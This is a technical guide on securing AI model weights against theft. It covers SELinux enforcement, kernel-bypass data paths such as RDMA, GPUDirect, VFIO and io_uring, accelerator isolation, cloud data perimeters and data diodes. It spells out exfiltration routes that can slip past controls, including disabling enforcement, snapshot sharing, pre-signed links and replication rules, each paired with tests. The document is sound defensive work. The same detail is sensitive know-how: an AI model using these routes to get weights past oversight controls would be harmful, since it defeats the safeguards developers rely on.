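The policy compiler rejects the generated line because of the earlier `neverallow` rule against `infer_t` writing files, if the developer has turned on `neverallow` checking. Android uses the same safeguard. Manufacturers may not alter its `neverallow` rules, and every device's policy must compile with them. A developer should write these rules before collecting any denials, while nobody is under pressure to get a broken job running.

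### A rollout procedure

1. **Make an inventory.** List every host that can read weights, with its mode, permissive types, storage mounts and plugins. Search installation scripts for `setenforce`, `selinux=0` and edits to the configuration file.
2. **Log in permissive mode.** Move disabled hosts to permissive mode and relabel their files. Nokia's *How do I enable SELinux in an NSP cluster?* requires every node to be permissive before any node starts enforcing, which exposes conflicts between machines early. Use test hosts with a dummy checkpoint, because permissive mode would not stop a real theft. Continue until the log covers rare events such as a model update and recovery from a crash.
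3. **Write the policy and review it.** Start from a list of what the program is supposed to do, and use the denials to find what the list missed. SELinux deliberately leaves some denials out of the log, which confused participants in the usability study, so turn on full logging if a program fails without an entry. A second person should approve any rule that lets a weight-reading type write a file, open a network connection or start a program under another type.
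4. **Enforce on inference servers first.** Begin with a few servers, confirm that they answer prompts normally, and check that they cannot copy the dummy checkpoint. Then extend enforcement to the other inference servers, to scheduled training jobs, and finally to machines where researchers work interactively.
5. **Provide exceptions that expire.** An engineer with a broken job needs a quick alternative to `setenforce 0`. An exception should name one host or process type, an owner, an approver and an end date, perhaps three days away. The host should lose access to the weights until it is enforcing again, so that the engineer can debug the job with a dummy checkpoint.
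6. **Set an alarm for changes of mode.** The kernel's audit system records when someone changes the mode or loads a policy. Send those records to a machine that the host's administrators do not control. A host that starts with `selinux=0` produces no such record, so the monitoring system should also ask each host for its mode regularly and treat silence as a failure.

Whether SELinux stays switched on will depend on the exception process. If approval takes two days, people will run `setenforce 0`, which stops enforcement in seconds. A developer should have someone on call during working hours who can fix denials, and should expect many requests in the first weeks.

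### Measures an assessor should request

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight-reading hosts enforcing | Compare reported modes with the full inventory | Any inference server below 100% |
| Permissive types that can read weights | Compare each host's permissive types with the policy's list of readers | Any at all on a production host |
| Age of exceptions | Count the days since each one began | Repeated renewals, or an end date that has passed |
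| Rules added after denials | Read the policy's change history | A new write or network rule with no second reviewer |
| Time to fix a denial | Measure from the engineer's report to a working job | A median longer than a working day |
| Time to raise an alarm | Change the mode on a test host without warning the operators | No response within minutes |

The first measure is easy to inflate. If 180 of a developer's 200 weight-reading hosts report that they are enforcing, the share is 90%, even if the other 20 sent no report. A nightly check also misses a host that someone makes permissive every morning and restores every evening. An assessor should therefore ask for the share of hours spent enforcing, calculated from the audit records. A host that is permissive for eight hours a day would then score 67%, although the nightly check would show it as fully compliant.

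## Closing the paths that avoid the operating system kernel

AI clusters use hardware that copies data between accelerators, storage and the network without involving the kernel, because the kernel would slow the copying down. A server that enforces SELinux can therefore still send out a checkpoint without SELinux checking the transfer. SELinux can usually check a program when it sets up a path for this kind of copying, but not each time the program uses that path. A defender has to restrict who may set up each path, and use equipment outside the host to limit where data can go.

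### An ordinary read and send

When a program opens a checkpoint, reads it and sends it over a TCP connection, the kernel carries out each step, so SELinux can refuse any of them.

| Step | What the kernel does | What SELinux checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open the checkpoint | Finds the file and gives the program a handle to it | Permission to search the directory and to open and read the file |
| Read from it | Copies data into the program's memory | Permission to read, if a label or the policy has changed since the file was opened |
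| Create a socket | Sets up one end of a connection | Permission to create that kind of socket |
| Connect | Contacts the other machine | Permission to connect to that port |
| Send | Copies the data and builds packets | Permission to write to the socket |
| Transmit | Passes the packets to the network card | Permission to send the packet, if the administrator has set up packet labels |

On a fast path, the program asks the kernel once to connect a device to a region of memory. The device then moves the data itself (direct memory access, or DMA), and the kernel never handles the read or the send. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) gives an example of a direct path that carries 50 gigabytes a second, twice what the server's CPU can pass on. At that rate, a one-terabyte checkpoint takes 20 seconds to transfer.

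### Remote direct memory access and partition keys

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory over a network without either kernel handling the data. Training clusters use it to exchange gradients and weights, usually over a specialised network called InfiniBand or over Ethernet using a protocol called RoCE.

An InfiniBand program communicates through a send queue and a receive queue, together called a queue pair. Jurgens (2017), in *[PATCH v7 0/9] SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA* explains that the program must make privileged system calls to initialise the pair. After that, the hardware generates the traffic without involving the kernel. Jurgens, then at the network company Mellanox, therefore put the SELinux check at initialisation and based it on partitions. An InfiniBand partition is much like a VLAN, a virtual network that shares physical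 cables with others. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and the hardware keeps the partitions separate.

1. The subnet manager, a central program that configures the network, tells each port which partitions it may use.
2. An administrator gives each partition key an SELinux label. *Infiniband Statements* documents the rule for this, which can cover a single key or a range.
3. When a program initialises a queue pair, it names a port and a key. SELinux checks whether the program's type has the "access" permission for that key.
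4. If the policy or the port's keys change later, the kernel checks existing queue pairs again and disables any that have lost permission.

This policy would let Alder's training job use only Alder's partition, and keep the earlier inference server off InfiniBand altogether:

```
allow alder_train_t alder_pkey_t:infiniband_pkey access;
neverallow alder_train_t ~alder_pkey_t:infiniband_pkey access;
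neverallow infer_t *:infiniband_pkey access;
neverallow { alder_train_t infer_t } *:infiniband_endport manage_subnet;
```

The last line stops both jobs from reconfiguring the network. Without it, any program that can send management commands through a port could try to change the partitions.

SELinux does not check how much data a job sends or which machine in the partition receives it. An assessor should therefore count every machine in a partition, including storage servers and gateways, as a place the weights can go. The partition key is a number that gives no cryptographic protection. A developer should run the subnet manager on a dedicated machine and turn on partition enforcement in the switches, so that a compromised host cannot simply use another model's key.

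The default policy offers little protection here. According to a note in Red Hat's bug tracker, it lets administrators and staff users access the default partition key and any unlabeled key, so each site has to label its own keys. On RoCE, Linux skips the partition check, so the developer has to rely on VLANs and switch rules. A physically separate network for the machines that read the weights, with no route to the rest of the company, is safer still.

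### Direct transfers to and from accelerator memory

Without special support, data leaving a GPU passes through the server's main memory on its way to the network card. GPUDirect RDMA lets the card read GPU memory directly. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), the network card's driver first calls NVIDIA's driver to pin the memory, which means fixing it in place and providing addresses the card can use. Pinning can take milliseconds, so communication libraries often leave memory pinned after a transfer and start later transfers without entering the kernel. One approval at pinning can therefore cover all the traffic for the rest of a job.

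NVIDIA's driver normally lets only the process that owns GPU memory pin it. Under an older method, the driver lets any program that knows two tokens pin the memory, without further checks. One token is a random 64-bit number, so guessing it is impractical, but software could still leak it. NVIDIA has deprecated the tokens but still supports them, so a developer should look for libraries that use them.

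SELinux does not label GPU memory, but it can control which programs open the device files for the GPU and the network card, and which InfiniBand partition keys those programs use. A host that doesn't need GPUDirect RDMA can also leave out `nvidia-peermem`, the kernel module that connects GPUs to NVIDIA's InfiniBand cards. Leaving it out may not close the path, though, because newer systems can use a Linux mechanism called dma-buf instead, so an assessor should test the path by attempting a transfer under the job's own SELinux type.

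GPUDirect Storage provides a similar path between GPU memory and a drive or storage network. The program still has to open the file, so SELinux can block a job that isn't allowed to access the checkpoint. Files transferred directly are usually opened in `O_DIRECT` mode, but NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* notes that since CUDA 12.2 the library can also use the direct path for files opened without it. Monitoring for `O_DIRECT` would therefore miss some transfers.

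NVIDIA distributes the kernel module for GPUDirect Storage separately from Linux, so it may not repeat the kernel's usual check when a file's label changes. A developer can test this by relabelling a dummy checkpoint while it is open and seeing whether reads stop. Some settings that look like security controls only change the path the data takes. For example, BeeGFS's *GPUDirect Storage Support* describes an option that turns off direct writes, but the library then makes the same writes through the ordinary path. Only file permissions and SELinux rules can forbid them.

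### The IOMMU and switches inside the server

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. The kernel gives it a table of permitted addresses for each device, and the IOMMU blocks direct memory access (DMA) to any others. Without it, a faulty or malicious network card could read any program's memory.

The IOMMU has long conflicted with GPUDirect. NVIDIA's general guide still requires administrators to turn the IOMMU off or set it to pass-through mode, which leaves addresses unchanged and so does not confine devices. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* advises against turning the IOMMU off, except on older Linux systems that cannot otherwise support direct transfers.

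Transfers between GPUs and network cards can also bypass the IOMMU. These devices often share a switch on PCI Express, the server's internal bus, and the switch can pass data between them without sending it up to the CPU, where the IOMMU is. Access Control Services (ACS) are switch settings that can force the data to go through the CPU. In a guide to GPUDirect Storage, NVIDIA (2020) told operators to disable both ACS and the IOMMU. A cluster built from installation scripts of that period may still have both disabled.

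NVIDIA's advice for newer hardware is more selective. *GPUDirect RDMA Testing*, which covers Grace Blackwell servers with ConnectX-8 network cards, specifies which ACS settings to enable on each part of the bus and calls for removing an old package, `nvidia-acs-disable`, that would turn them all off. Under the new settings, requests from the GPU go up towards the CPU, but the network card has a special function that can still reach the GPU directly. The card and its firmware therefore remain trusted parts of the system.

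The command `rdma_topo check` verifies the settings on these servers. Virtual functions, which are slices of a network card that administrators can assign to virtual machines, do not have the direct path unless someone enables it. An assessor should ask for a list of the exceptions.

### Drivers outside the kernel

Some programs control a device themselves to avoid the kernel's overhead. DPDK is a common toolkit for doing this with network cards, and SPDK does the same for drives. On Linux they normally use a framework called VFIO:

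1. An administrator detaches the device from its kernel driver and attaches it to VFIO.
2. The administrator frees every other device in the same IOMMU group, because the IOMMU cannot reliably isolate devices within a group from one another. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, a device belongs to group 26.
3. The program opens the group's device file, in this case `/dev/vfio/26`, and SELinux checks whether its type may do so.
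4. The program sends commands straight to the device.

After the third step, SELinux checks none of the program's packets or disk reads. A storage driver of this kind works with the drive's raw blocks, so it can read every file on the drive regardless of its label. The IOMMU still limits which memory the device can reach, but it doesn't control where a network card sends data, so a switch outside the server must restrict the destinations.

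Administrators should allow VFIO only for the few programs that need it, and never for a drive that also holds other models' weights. They should forbid UIO, an older framework that Debian's *vfio.rst* describes as having "no notion of IOMMU protection". They should also keep VFIO's mode without IOMMU protection turned off.

Giving a device to a virtual machine uses the same framework. The guest's own kernel then runs the device, and SELinux on the host controls only whether the virtual machine's process can access it. Anyone with root access inside the guest can switch off the guest's SELinux policy and use the network card freely. The developer should therefore assign the guest a virtual function whose VLAN or partition it cannot change, and filter the guest's traffic at the switch.

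### io_uring stays inside the kernel

Linux programs normally use a system call to ask the kernel for each read or send, and many security monitors work by watching those calls. With io_uring, a program instead places requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel. A kernel thread can collect the requests, so the program may not need a system call for each one. In April 2025 the security company ARMO demonstrated Curing, a program that used io_uring to read files and communicate over the network. Falco, a popular monitor, did not detect it.

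SELinux checks the operation rather than the system call, so it still applies to requests made through io_uring. If the policy doesn't allow `infer_t` to create a TCP socket, trying to create one through io_uring will also fail. A defender whose alerts rely on system calls should add a monitor that uses the kernel's security hooks.

The rings create a different problem for SELinux, which Moore (2021), in *[PATCH v4 6/8] lsm,io_uring*, set out to fix. A ring inherits the identity of the process that created it, and programs can register further identities with it. If a process shares its ring, another process might submit requests under an identity with more rights. SELinux can control the sharing through a label on the ring, and it has four permissions specific to io_uring:

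| Permission | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `allowed` | Creating a ring at all |
| `sqpoll` | Starting a kernel thread to collect requests |
| `override_creds` | Running a request under a different identity |
| `cmd` | Sending commands specific to a device or file type |

SELinux normally compares a requested identity with that of the program making the request, but when a ring uses the kernel thread that `sqpoll` permits, SELinux can only compare it with the ring's identity. The `cmd` permission can let a program send raw commands to some drives. A job that reads weights should have `sqpoll`, `cmd` or `override_creds` only if its owner can show why it needs that permission.

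Mahfooz (2025), in *[PATCH v3 2/2] lsm,io_uring*, proposed the `allowed` permission as a simple way to block io_uring altogether. The permission is now part of Linux. A critic objected that the patch would let io_uring's developers avoid responsibility for working safely with security modules. Moore replied that it added a check without replacing any existing ones. An administrator can also turn io_uring off for a whole host by setting `kernel.io_uring_disabled` to 2.

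A new permission may have no effect if the host's policy is older than its kernel, because many distributions configure SELinux to allow any permission that the policy does not define. The command `sestatus` shows this setting as "deny_unknown". An assessor should check it and confirm that the policy defines the io_uring and InfiniBand permissions.

### When the kernel itself fails

SELinux is part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can turn off enforcement. The attacker can also read any process's memory and change the IOMMU's tables. The policy for `infer_t` is therefore reliable only if the kernel is uncompromised, and AI has made that riskier to assume.

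In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

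One of those benchmarks, ExploitGym, has 898 real flaws from the Linux kernel, a browser engine and other programs. Models receive a description of each flaw and try to exploit the flaw to run their own code. The test turns off standard protections, so its scores do not measure how often an attack would work on a well-configured server.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations that used the model to secure their software, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 average. But these organisations spent far more on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

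Better exploitation matters most after a fix becomes public, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI concludes that developers would need to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks if such models became widely available. A weight enclave could be slow to patch because all its code must first pass testing and signing. A developer should prepare a faster procedure for kernel fixes, measure the hours from a fix's release to its installation on the last host, and remove kernel modules that no job uses.

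Controls outside the host can keep working after the host's kernel is compromised. A switch will still block traffic to forbidden addresses, and a subnet manager on another machine will still deny the host a new partition. To test this, the developer can give a tester root access to an isolated host with SELinux turned off and see where the tester can send a dummy checkpoint.

### Accelerators that do not trust the host

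Network controls limit where a compromised host can send weights, but do not stop the host from reading them. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators in weight enclaves to keep the weights from the host entirely. The accelerator would control access to its own memory, and even a host administrator could not override it. Weights would be readable only inside the accelerator:

1. The weights arrive in encrypted form, and the host passes them on without having the key.
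2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to a region of memory.
3. It decrypts the weights there and runs the job.
4. It encrypts any data that has to leave before it lets the host read that memory again.

The accelerator would keep its keys in a separate secure component. A key built in during manufacturing would let the accelerator prove its identity and which firmware it had started with, a process called attestation. Accelerators would also encrypt the links between them, since large models run across many chips. Under these rules, a network card using GPUDirect RDMA could no longer read unencrypted weights from GPU memory.

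The draft also requires a valid signature on all code that runs on the accelerator, from its firmware to individual operations such as matrix multiplication. Signatures alone would not be enough, because a compromised host could combine approved operations to leak data. Multiplying a weight matrix W by the identity matrix I gives W again:

W × I = W.

If the host can order that multiplication and then a routine that returns the result, it gets the weights, even though both operations have valid signatures. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and describe two defences. The firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the CPU. Or the developer could merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it does not leak data. They do not know whether either defence is practical for training,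 inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Interpretability is probably the hardest case, because researchers keep changing which internal values they want to see.

### What current chips lack

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already offer confidential computing, which protects a job from the host's operating system and the cloud provider. The draft standard identifies three gaps in current products:

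- **Dependence on the CPU.** Blackwell relies on a protected environment in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that environment can also expose the GPU.
- **Physical attacks.** Manufacturers do not promise protection against someone who can tamper with the hardware.
- **Composition attacks.** Current products have no mechanism to prevent them.

An attack called TEE.fail exploited the first two gaps. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could make an unprotected GPU job appear protected. The attack required physical access to the server, so locked racks and tamper detection remain necessary.

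*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that current GPUs restrict access to their memory but do not encrypt its contents, so a hardware probe might still recover the weights. One unprotected machine in a group also breaks the protection. The paper says that most inference runs without confidential computing and cites earlier work that found it adds 10–20% more delay. The overhead depends on the job. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured less than 7% for typical language-model requests on one Hopper GPU, and almost none for the largest models.

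As a partial remedy, Jain and colleagues scatter and shuffle the weights in GPU memory, so that someone who copies the raw memory cannot easily reassemble the model. The method needs no new hardware and has little effect on speed, but it does not help if the attacker controls the host's operating system.

Newer hardware closes some of these gaps. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend confidential computing across the CPUs, GPUs and links of a whole rack, which would help with models too large for one server. The CPU is still part of the protected system, so a buyer should ask whether the GPU's memory stays protected if the CPU's protection fails. New security features take years to design into a chip, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be ready for their 2028–2029 target.

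The draft would have developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The last row of the following table includes those tests. The tests in the other rows use a dummy checkpoint and should run under the same SELinux type as the real job.

| Path | What SELinux checks | What else limits it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file and network access | Every open, connection and send | Firewall | Try to send the checkpoint to a test address |
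| RDMA on InfiniBand | Device file and partition key | Subnet manager and switches | Request another model's partition, then repeat with SELinux off |
| RDMA on Ethernet | Device file | VLANs, switch rules or a separate network | Try to reach a machine outside the enclave |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Device files, plus the partition key on InfiniBand | ACS settings and the network | Run `rdma_topo check` where supported, then try a transfer out of the partition |
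| GPUDirect Storage | Opening the file | The storage server's own access rules | Try a forbidden write, then relabel an open file and see whether reads stop |
| Driver outside the kernel | VFIO device file | IOMMU and switch rules | List the programs that can open VFIO devices, and confirm that UIO is off |
| Device in a virtual machine | The virtual machine's access to the device | IOMMU, and a fixed VLAN or partition | As root in the guest, try to reach a forbidden address |
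| io_uring | Files and sockets as usual, plus four permissions | The host-wide off switch | Repeat the first test through io_uring and confirm that it raises an alert |
| Compromised kernel | Nothing reliable | Switches, the subnet manager and accelerator isolation | Give a tester root on an isolated host with SELinux off |
| Accelerator memory | Device file only | The accelerator's own isolation and signature checks | Try to read its memory from the host and load unsigned firmware, then verify its attestation |

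## Blocking copies to outside cloud accounts

Many developers keep checkpoints in cloud object storage, which holds files in containers called buckets. An engineer who is allowed to read a company bucket can often write to a bucket in a personal account from the same machine. A data perimeter is a set of central cloud policies that check the accounts and networks involved in a request, as well as the user's permissions. It can stop most direct copies to outside accounts, but it does not distinguish weights from other data. It also needs extra rules for features that share data without an ordinary upload.

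On Amazon Web Services (AWS), writing to a bucket in someone else's account requires permission from both the caller's own account and the bucket's owner. An engineer with a personal account can grant the owner's permission themselves. AWS gives the example of a developer who sets a personal bucket to accept uploads made with company credentials. The upload then succeeds if the company lets that developer write to any bucket. The developer could also use personal credentials on a company machine, in which case the company's user permissions would not apply to the upload.

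### Identities, resources and networks

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines a perimeter by three conditions: the identity is trusted, the resource is trusted, and the request comes from an expected network. An identity is a user or a role that a program takes on. A company's AWS accounts form an organisation with its own ID, and policies use values called condition keys to compare the caller's organisation ID with the resource's. An endpoint is a private connection from a company's cloud network to an AWS service.

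| Policy | What it applies to | When it refuses a request |
|---|---|---|
| Service control policy (SCP) | Company identities, wherever they are | The resource's organisation (`aws:ResourceOrgID`) is not the company |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | Company resources, whoever is calling | The caller's organisation (`aws:PrincipalOrgID`) is not the company, or the request comes from neither a company address (`aws:SourceIp`) nor a company endpoint (`aws:VpceOrgID`) |
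| Endpoint policy | Requests through that endpoint | The caller or the resource is outside the company's organisation |

These policies limit access but do not grant it. According to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, a request also needs ordinary permission, and an RCP overrides a bucket policy that allows more. A bucket's owner can therefore narrow access but cannot widen it beyond the central limit, as with the discretionary property in the Bell–LaPadula model.

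A personal account may belong to no organisation, so a request to it has no `aws:ResourceOrgID` to compare. The usual SCP treats the missing value as a mismatch and refuses the request. An endpoint policy lists what to allow, so it needs a comparison that fails when the value is missing. Mooney warns in *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations* that `StringEqualsIfExists` would let through an upload to such an account, while `StringEquals` would block it.

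AWS services also need exceptions, because they often work from AWS's network under AWS identities. CloudTrail, for example, records activity in an account and writes the log to a company bucket. The exception should check `aws:SourceOrgID`, which identifies the organisation the service is working for. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* explains that without this check, a misconfigured bucket would be open to AWS services working for any customer.

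### Four attempts

In this example, the company has set all three policies, and its machines reach AWS only through its own endpoint.

| Attempt | SCP | RCP | Endpoint policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company identity reads a company bucket from a company machine | Passes | Passes | Passes | Allowed |
| Company identity writes to a personal bucket from a company machine | Refuses | Does not apply | Refuses | Stopped |
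| Personal identity writes to a personal bucket from a company machine | Does not apply | Does not apply | Refuses | Stopped |
| Company identity reads a company bucket from a home laptop | Passes | Refuses | Does not apply | Stopped |

The RCP doesn't block uploads to a personal bucket because it covers only the company's own resources. The SCP blocks these uploads when they use company credentials, even from home, because it applies to the identity.

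Only the endpoint policy stops an upload with personal credentials. If the machine has an internet connection, the request can go to AWS's public address and avoid the endpoint. Machines that read weights should therefore have no route out except the endpoint. Engineers can also sign in to AWS's website from a browser. In June 2026, AWS extended RCPs to cover sign-in (AWS, 2026), so a company can restrict sign-in to expected networks. Console Private Access controls which accounts people can reach from the company's network.

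The home laptop passes the SCP because the SCP in this example checks only the destination. An SCP can also check networks, but AWS describes this as more difficult. Some services use a company role to make calls from AWS's network, and a broad rule would break those services. AWS therefore recommends applying the network check only to the identities most open to misuse, which administrators mark with a tag.

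### How companies use perimeters

Few companies appear to have all these policies. Mooney reports that in a 2025 study by Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, about 40% of organisations used data perimeters, mostly through policies on individual resources. Fewer than 1% of those used SCPs or RCPs for this, or fewer than one in 250 of all organisations. Another 13% of the perimeter users had endpoint policies, but most of these checked only the caller's account. Such a policy would stop the upload with personal credentials but allow a company identity to write to a personal bucket. Datadog's figures may not represent AI developers, who have more reason than most companies to restrict copying.

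Policies on individual buckets are a form of discretionary control, because anyone with permission to edit one can remove its restrictions. Mooney tested this by simulating an attacker who had taken over a company role. The attacker used the role to replace a bucket's policy with one that gave an outside account access, then used that account to download a test file. An RCP would have blocked the download regardless of the bucket's policy.

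A series of thefts in 2024 resembled the home-laptop attempt, though the attackers took customer records rather than model weights. They used stolen passwords to log in to customers' databases at Snowflake, a cloud data company. In June, the security firm Mandiant reported that about 165 organisations might have been exposed and that the affected accounts did not restrict logins to known networks. Such a restriction could have blocked the attackers even though their passwords were valid.

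### Google Cloud's service perimeters

Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls draws a perimeter around chosen projects and networks. Resources inside can exchange data freely, but requests to Google services across the boundary fail unless an administrator has written a rule to allow them. In Google Cloud's example, a copy between two buckets succeeds if both are inside the same perimeter and fails if one is outside. A machine on a network inside the perimeter cannot reach an outside bucket, whether it uses company or personal credentials. Requests from the internet, such as those from the home laptop, also fail by default.

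The perimeter covers only Google's services, so it does not stop an upload to another company's website. It also does not fully control metadata, such as bucket names, which could carry an encryption key.

Administrators have to choose which Google services a network can reach. Google offers a restricted address that leads only to services that support perimeters, and a private address that also leads to others. Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters* warns that a malicious user can reach the consumer versions of Gmail and Drive through the private address. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to specify which services a network may reach through the private address, according to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*. According to the same notes, rules can now name an AI agent's identity, so an agent can have narrower access than the researcher it works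 for.

According to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls*, the controls cover more than a hundred services, including AI training jobs and model endpoints. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* lists NetApp Volumes, a shared file service, as fully supported but excludes reads and writes over the network file system. A developer that keeps checkpoints there would need separate network rules for that traffic.

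Dry run mode logs requests that the rules already in force allow but a new perimeter would refuse. It still lets them through, much like SELinux's permissive mode. Google Cloud suggests that a company unable to fix a perimeter's problems can leave it in dry run and watch the logs. For weights, this would be a poor substitute for enforcement, because the log entry would appear after the copy had succeeded.

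### Azure's network security perimeter

Microsoft Azure's perimeter covers platform services, such as storage accounts and key vaults. Once an administrator turns on enforced mode, those services can communicate with one another but block other public traffic unless a rule allows it. Incoming rules can allow an address range or a subscription, Azure's unit for grouping resources. Outgoing rules specify the destination's domain. The default is transition mode, which records traffic so administrators can plan their rules.

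The perimeter controls traffic to and from the storage service, but there is an exception. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters*, a practitioner's series of tests, explains that the perimeter logs traffic arriving through a private endpoint but does not restrict it. A company machine could therefore read a checkpoint through a private endpoint and upload it to a personal account. A firewall on the machine's network has to block that upload, because the machine is not a member of the perimeter.

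Enforced mode has also been hard to use. It blocked services from sending their logs to a central store unless the store was in the same perimeter, and a resource can belong to only one perimeter. Links between perimeters would solve this, but Journey of the Geek found them still in preview and limited to ten per perimeter. Microsoft also lists Azure Backup as unsupported for storage accounts inside a perimeter. A developer should resolve both problems before relying on enforcement, because they give administrators a reason to return to transition mode.

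| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from a company machine to a personal bucket | SCP and endpoint policy refuse | Perimeter refuses | Needs a network firewall |
| Read from a home laptop | RCP refuses | Perimeter refuses by default | Perimeter refuses by default |
| Trial before enforcement | Test accounts first, then larger groups | Dry run mode | Transition mode |
| Services covered in 2026 | 44 entries for RCPs | More than 100 | Ten, three of them in preview |

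The counts are not directly comparable, because the AWS figure covers only RCPs. RCPs covered five services when they launched in November 2024. Native found that, as of August 2026, they still did not cover Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, or Lambda, which runs customers' code. An existing policy applies to a newly supported service only if it names that service, so a rule written for storage has to be updated by hand to cover anything else.

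### What slips past a perimeter

A snapshot is a saved copy of a disk, and a machine image is a template for starting new servers. Either can contain a checkpoint. Sharing one with an outside account changes a setting on the developer's own resource, so a check on which organisation owns the resource does not catch it. No data crosses the developer's network either, so a limit on outgoing bandwidth would not slow the copy. AWS provides separate service control policy (SCP) statements that block sharing of disk snapshots, database snapshots and machine images. A new SCP does not undo earlier sharing, so the developer also has to list and remove existing shares.

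A **pre-signed link** lets anyone who has it use a file for a limited time. AWS treats the download as a request from the identity that created the link, so it passes the check on the caller's organisation. The RCP's network check still blocks downloads from outside the company's network. Azure's equivalent is the shared access signature. Microsoft says Azure rejects these signatures for traffic within a perimeter and under rules that admit a subscription, but does not mention this restriction for rules that admit an address range. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published such a link to share open-source models. The link gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers.

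**Replication rules.** A replication rule makes the storage service copy new files to another bucket automatically. The service makes these copies from AWS's network, so companies often exempt its role from network checks. An SCP that covers every operation should still block copies to an outside destination. Mooney's example SCP lists only four storage operations and omits the separate permission for replication. A developer should add it to the list and restrict who can create replication rules.

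**Provider-owned buckets.** Some AWS features need access to buckets that AWS owns. SageMaker, its machine-learning service, reads pre-trained models from one, and AWS says its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, uploads files to others. Each exception to the block should cover only the bucket and operations the feature needs. Exceptions for business partners should also name the partner's account. If a partner deletes a bucket, a stranger could create one with the same name, and an exception based only on the name would allow access to it.

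SCPs and RCPs do not apply in an organisation's management account, where administrators set these policies. The developer should keep weights out of that account and let very few people log in to it. RCPs also exempt service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work. A company can also exempt tagged roles from its network check, but AWS warns that it must then check the caller's organisation too, because an outsider could put the same tag on a role in their own account.

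To test a perimeter, a defender needs a dummy file, one account inside the organisation and one outside it.

| Route | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot or image | Share an empty one with the outside account | AWS refuses |
| Bucket policy | Admit the outside account, then read the dummy file from it | The read fails |
| Pre-signed link | Create a link to the dummy file and open it from a home network | The download fails |
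| Replication | Set a rule that copies a test bucket to the outside account | No copy arrives |
| Provider-owned bucket | Compare each exception with the features in use | Each has a current need and names specific operations |
| Unsupported service | Compare the services in use with the provider's current list | Accounts with weights cannot use the missing ones |
| Exemption tag | Try to add the tag as an ordinary engineer | AWS refuses |
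| Another company's website | Upload the dummy file to a test site | The firewall blocks it |

The defender should also confirm that each attempt appears in the logs. CloudTrail does not record reads and writes of individual files unless an administrator turns that on. Mooney recommends an SCP that prevents ordinary roles from stopping the log, redirecting it or narrowing what it records.

### How close a perimeter comes to mandatory control

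Administrators set a data perimeter centrally and users cannot waive it, which is the main property of mandatory access control. The provider enforces it outside the developer's machines, so an attacker who takes over a host could switch off SELinux but not the perimeter. However, the developer has to trust the provider's code and cannot inspect all of it, so the perimeter falls short of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be verifiable.

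In Bell–LaPadula terms, a company-wide perimeter has only two labels, Inside and Outside. It does not examine files, so compressing or encrypting a checkpoint does not affect whether an upload succeeds. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, converted documents to PDFs before uploading them. A check on the destination could have blocked the upload in any format, if his laptop's traffic had been routed through it. But the perimeter also allows any copy between two company buckets, however many employees can read the second one.

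A smaller perimeter around the weights would fix much of this. On AWS, the developer can put every account that holds weights into one organisational unit and use `aws:ResourceOrgPaths` to block writes from that unit to anything outside it. Jobs in the unit could still read Internal settings but could not write to Internal buckets, as the star-property requires.

The SCP alone would not be enough, because AWS checks each request separately and keeps no record of what a program has already read. If an engineer has one role inside the unit and another outside it, a program could read a checkpoint with the first role and write it to an Internal bucket with the second, and AWS would allow both requests. Under Bell–LaPadula, the program's label would block the write. The developer can get a similar result by allowing reads of weights only through the weight enclave's endpoint, and giving that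 endpoint a policy that permits writes only to the unit's resources. That policy applies to every identity on the network, so the program could not avoid it by changing roles.

On Google Cloud, the developer can put the projects that hold weights in their own perimeter, which should connect to the rest of the company only through rules for specific transfers. Google also offers perimeter bridges, but Google Cloud explains that a bridge gives the projects on both sides equal access, so a bridge used to bring training data in would also let weights out.

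## Connecting the weight network through guards and data diodes

On a network the developer owns, hardware can close the outward path that a cloud perimeter bridge leaves open. A data diode carries data in only one direction, so it suits almost everything a weight enclave has to import. Evaluation results and generated text still have to leave, and should pass through a guard that inspects each item and blocks whatever the policy forbids. Checkpoints should leave only on encrypted drives, if at all.

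### How a data diode works

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so nothing can travel back even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. A diode that points into the enclave enforces the star-property in hardware, since less sensitive data can move up but nothing can move down. It is also simple enough to check completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

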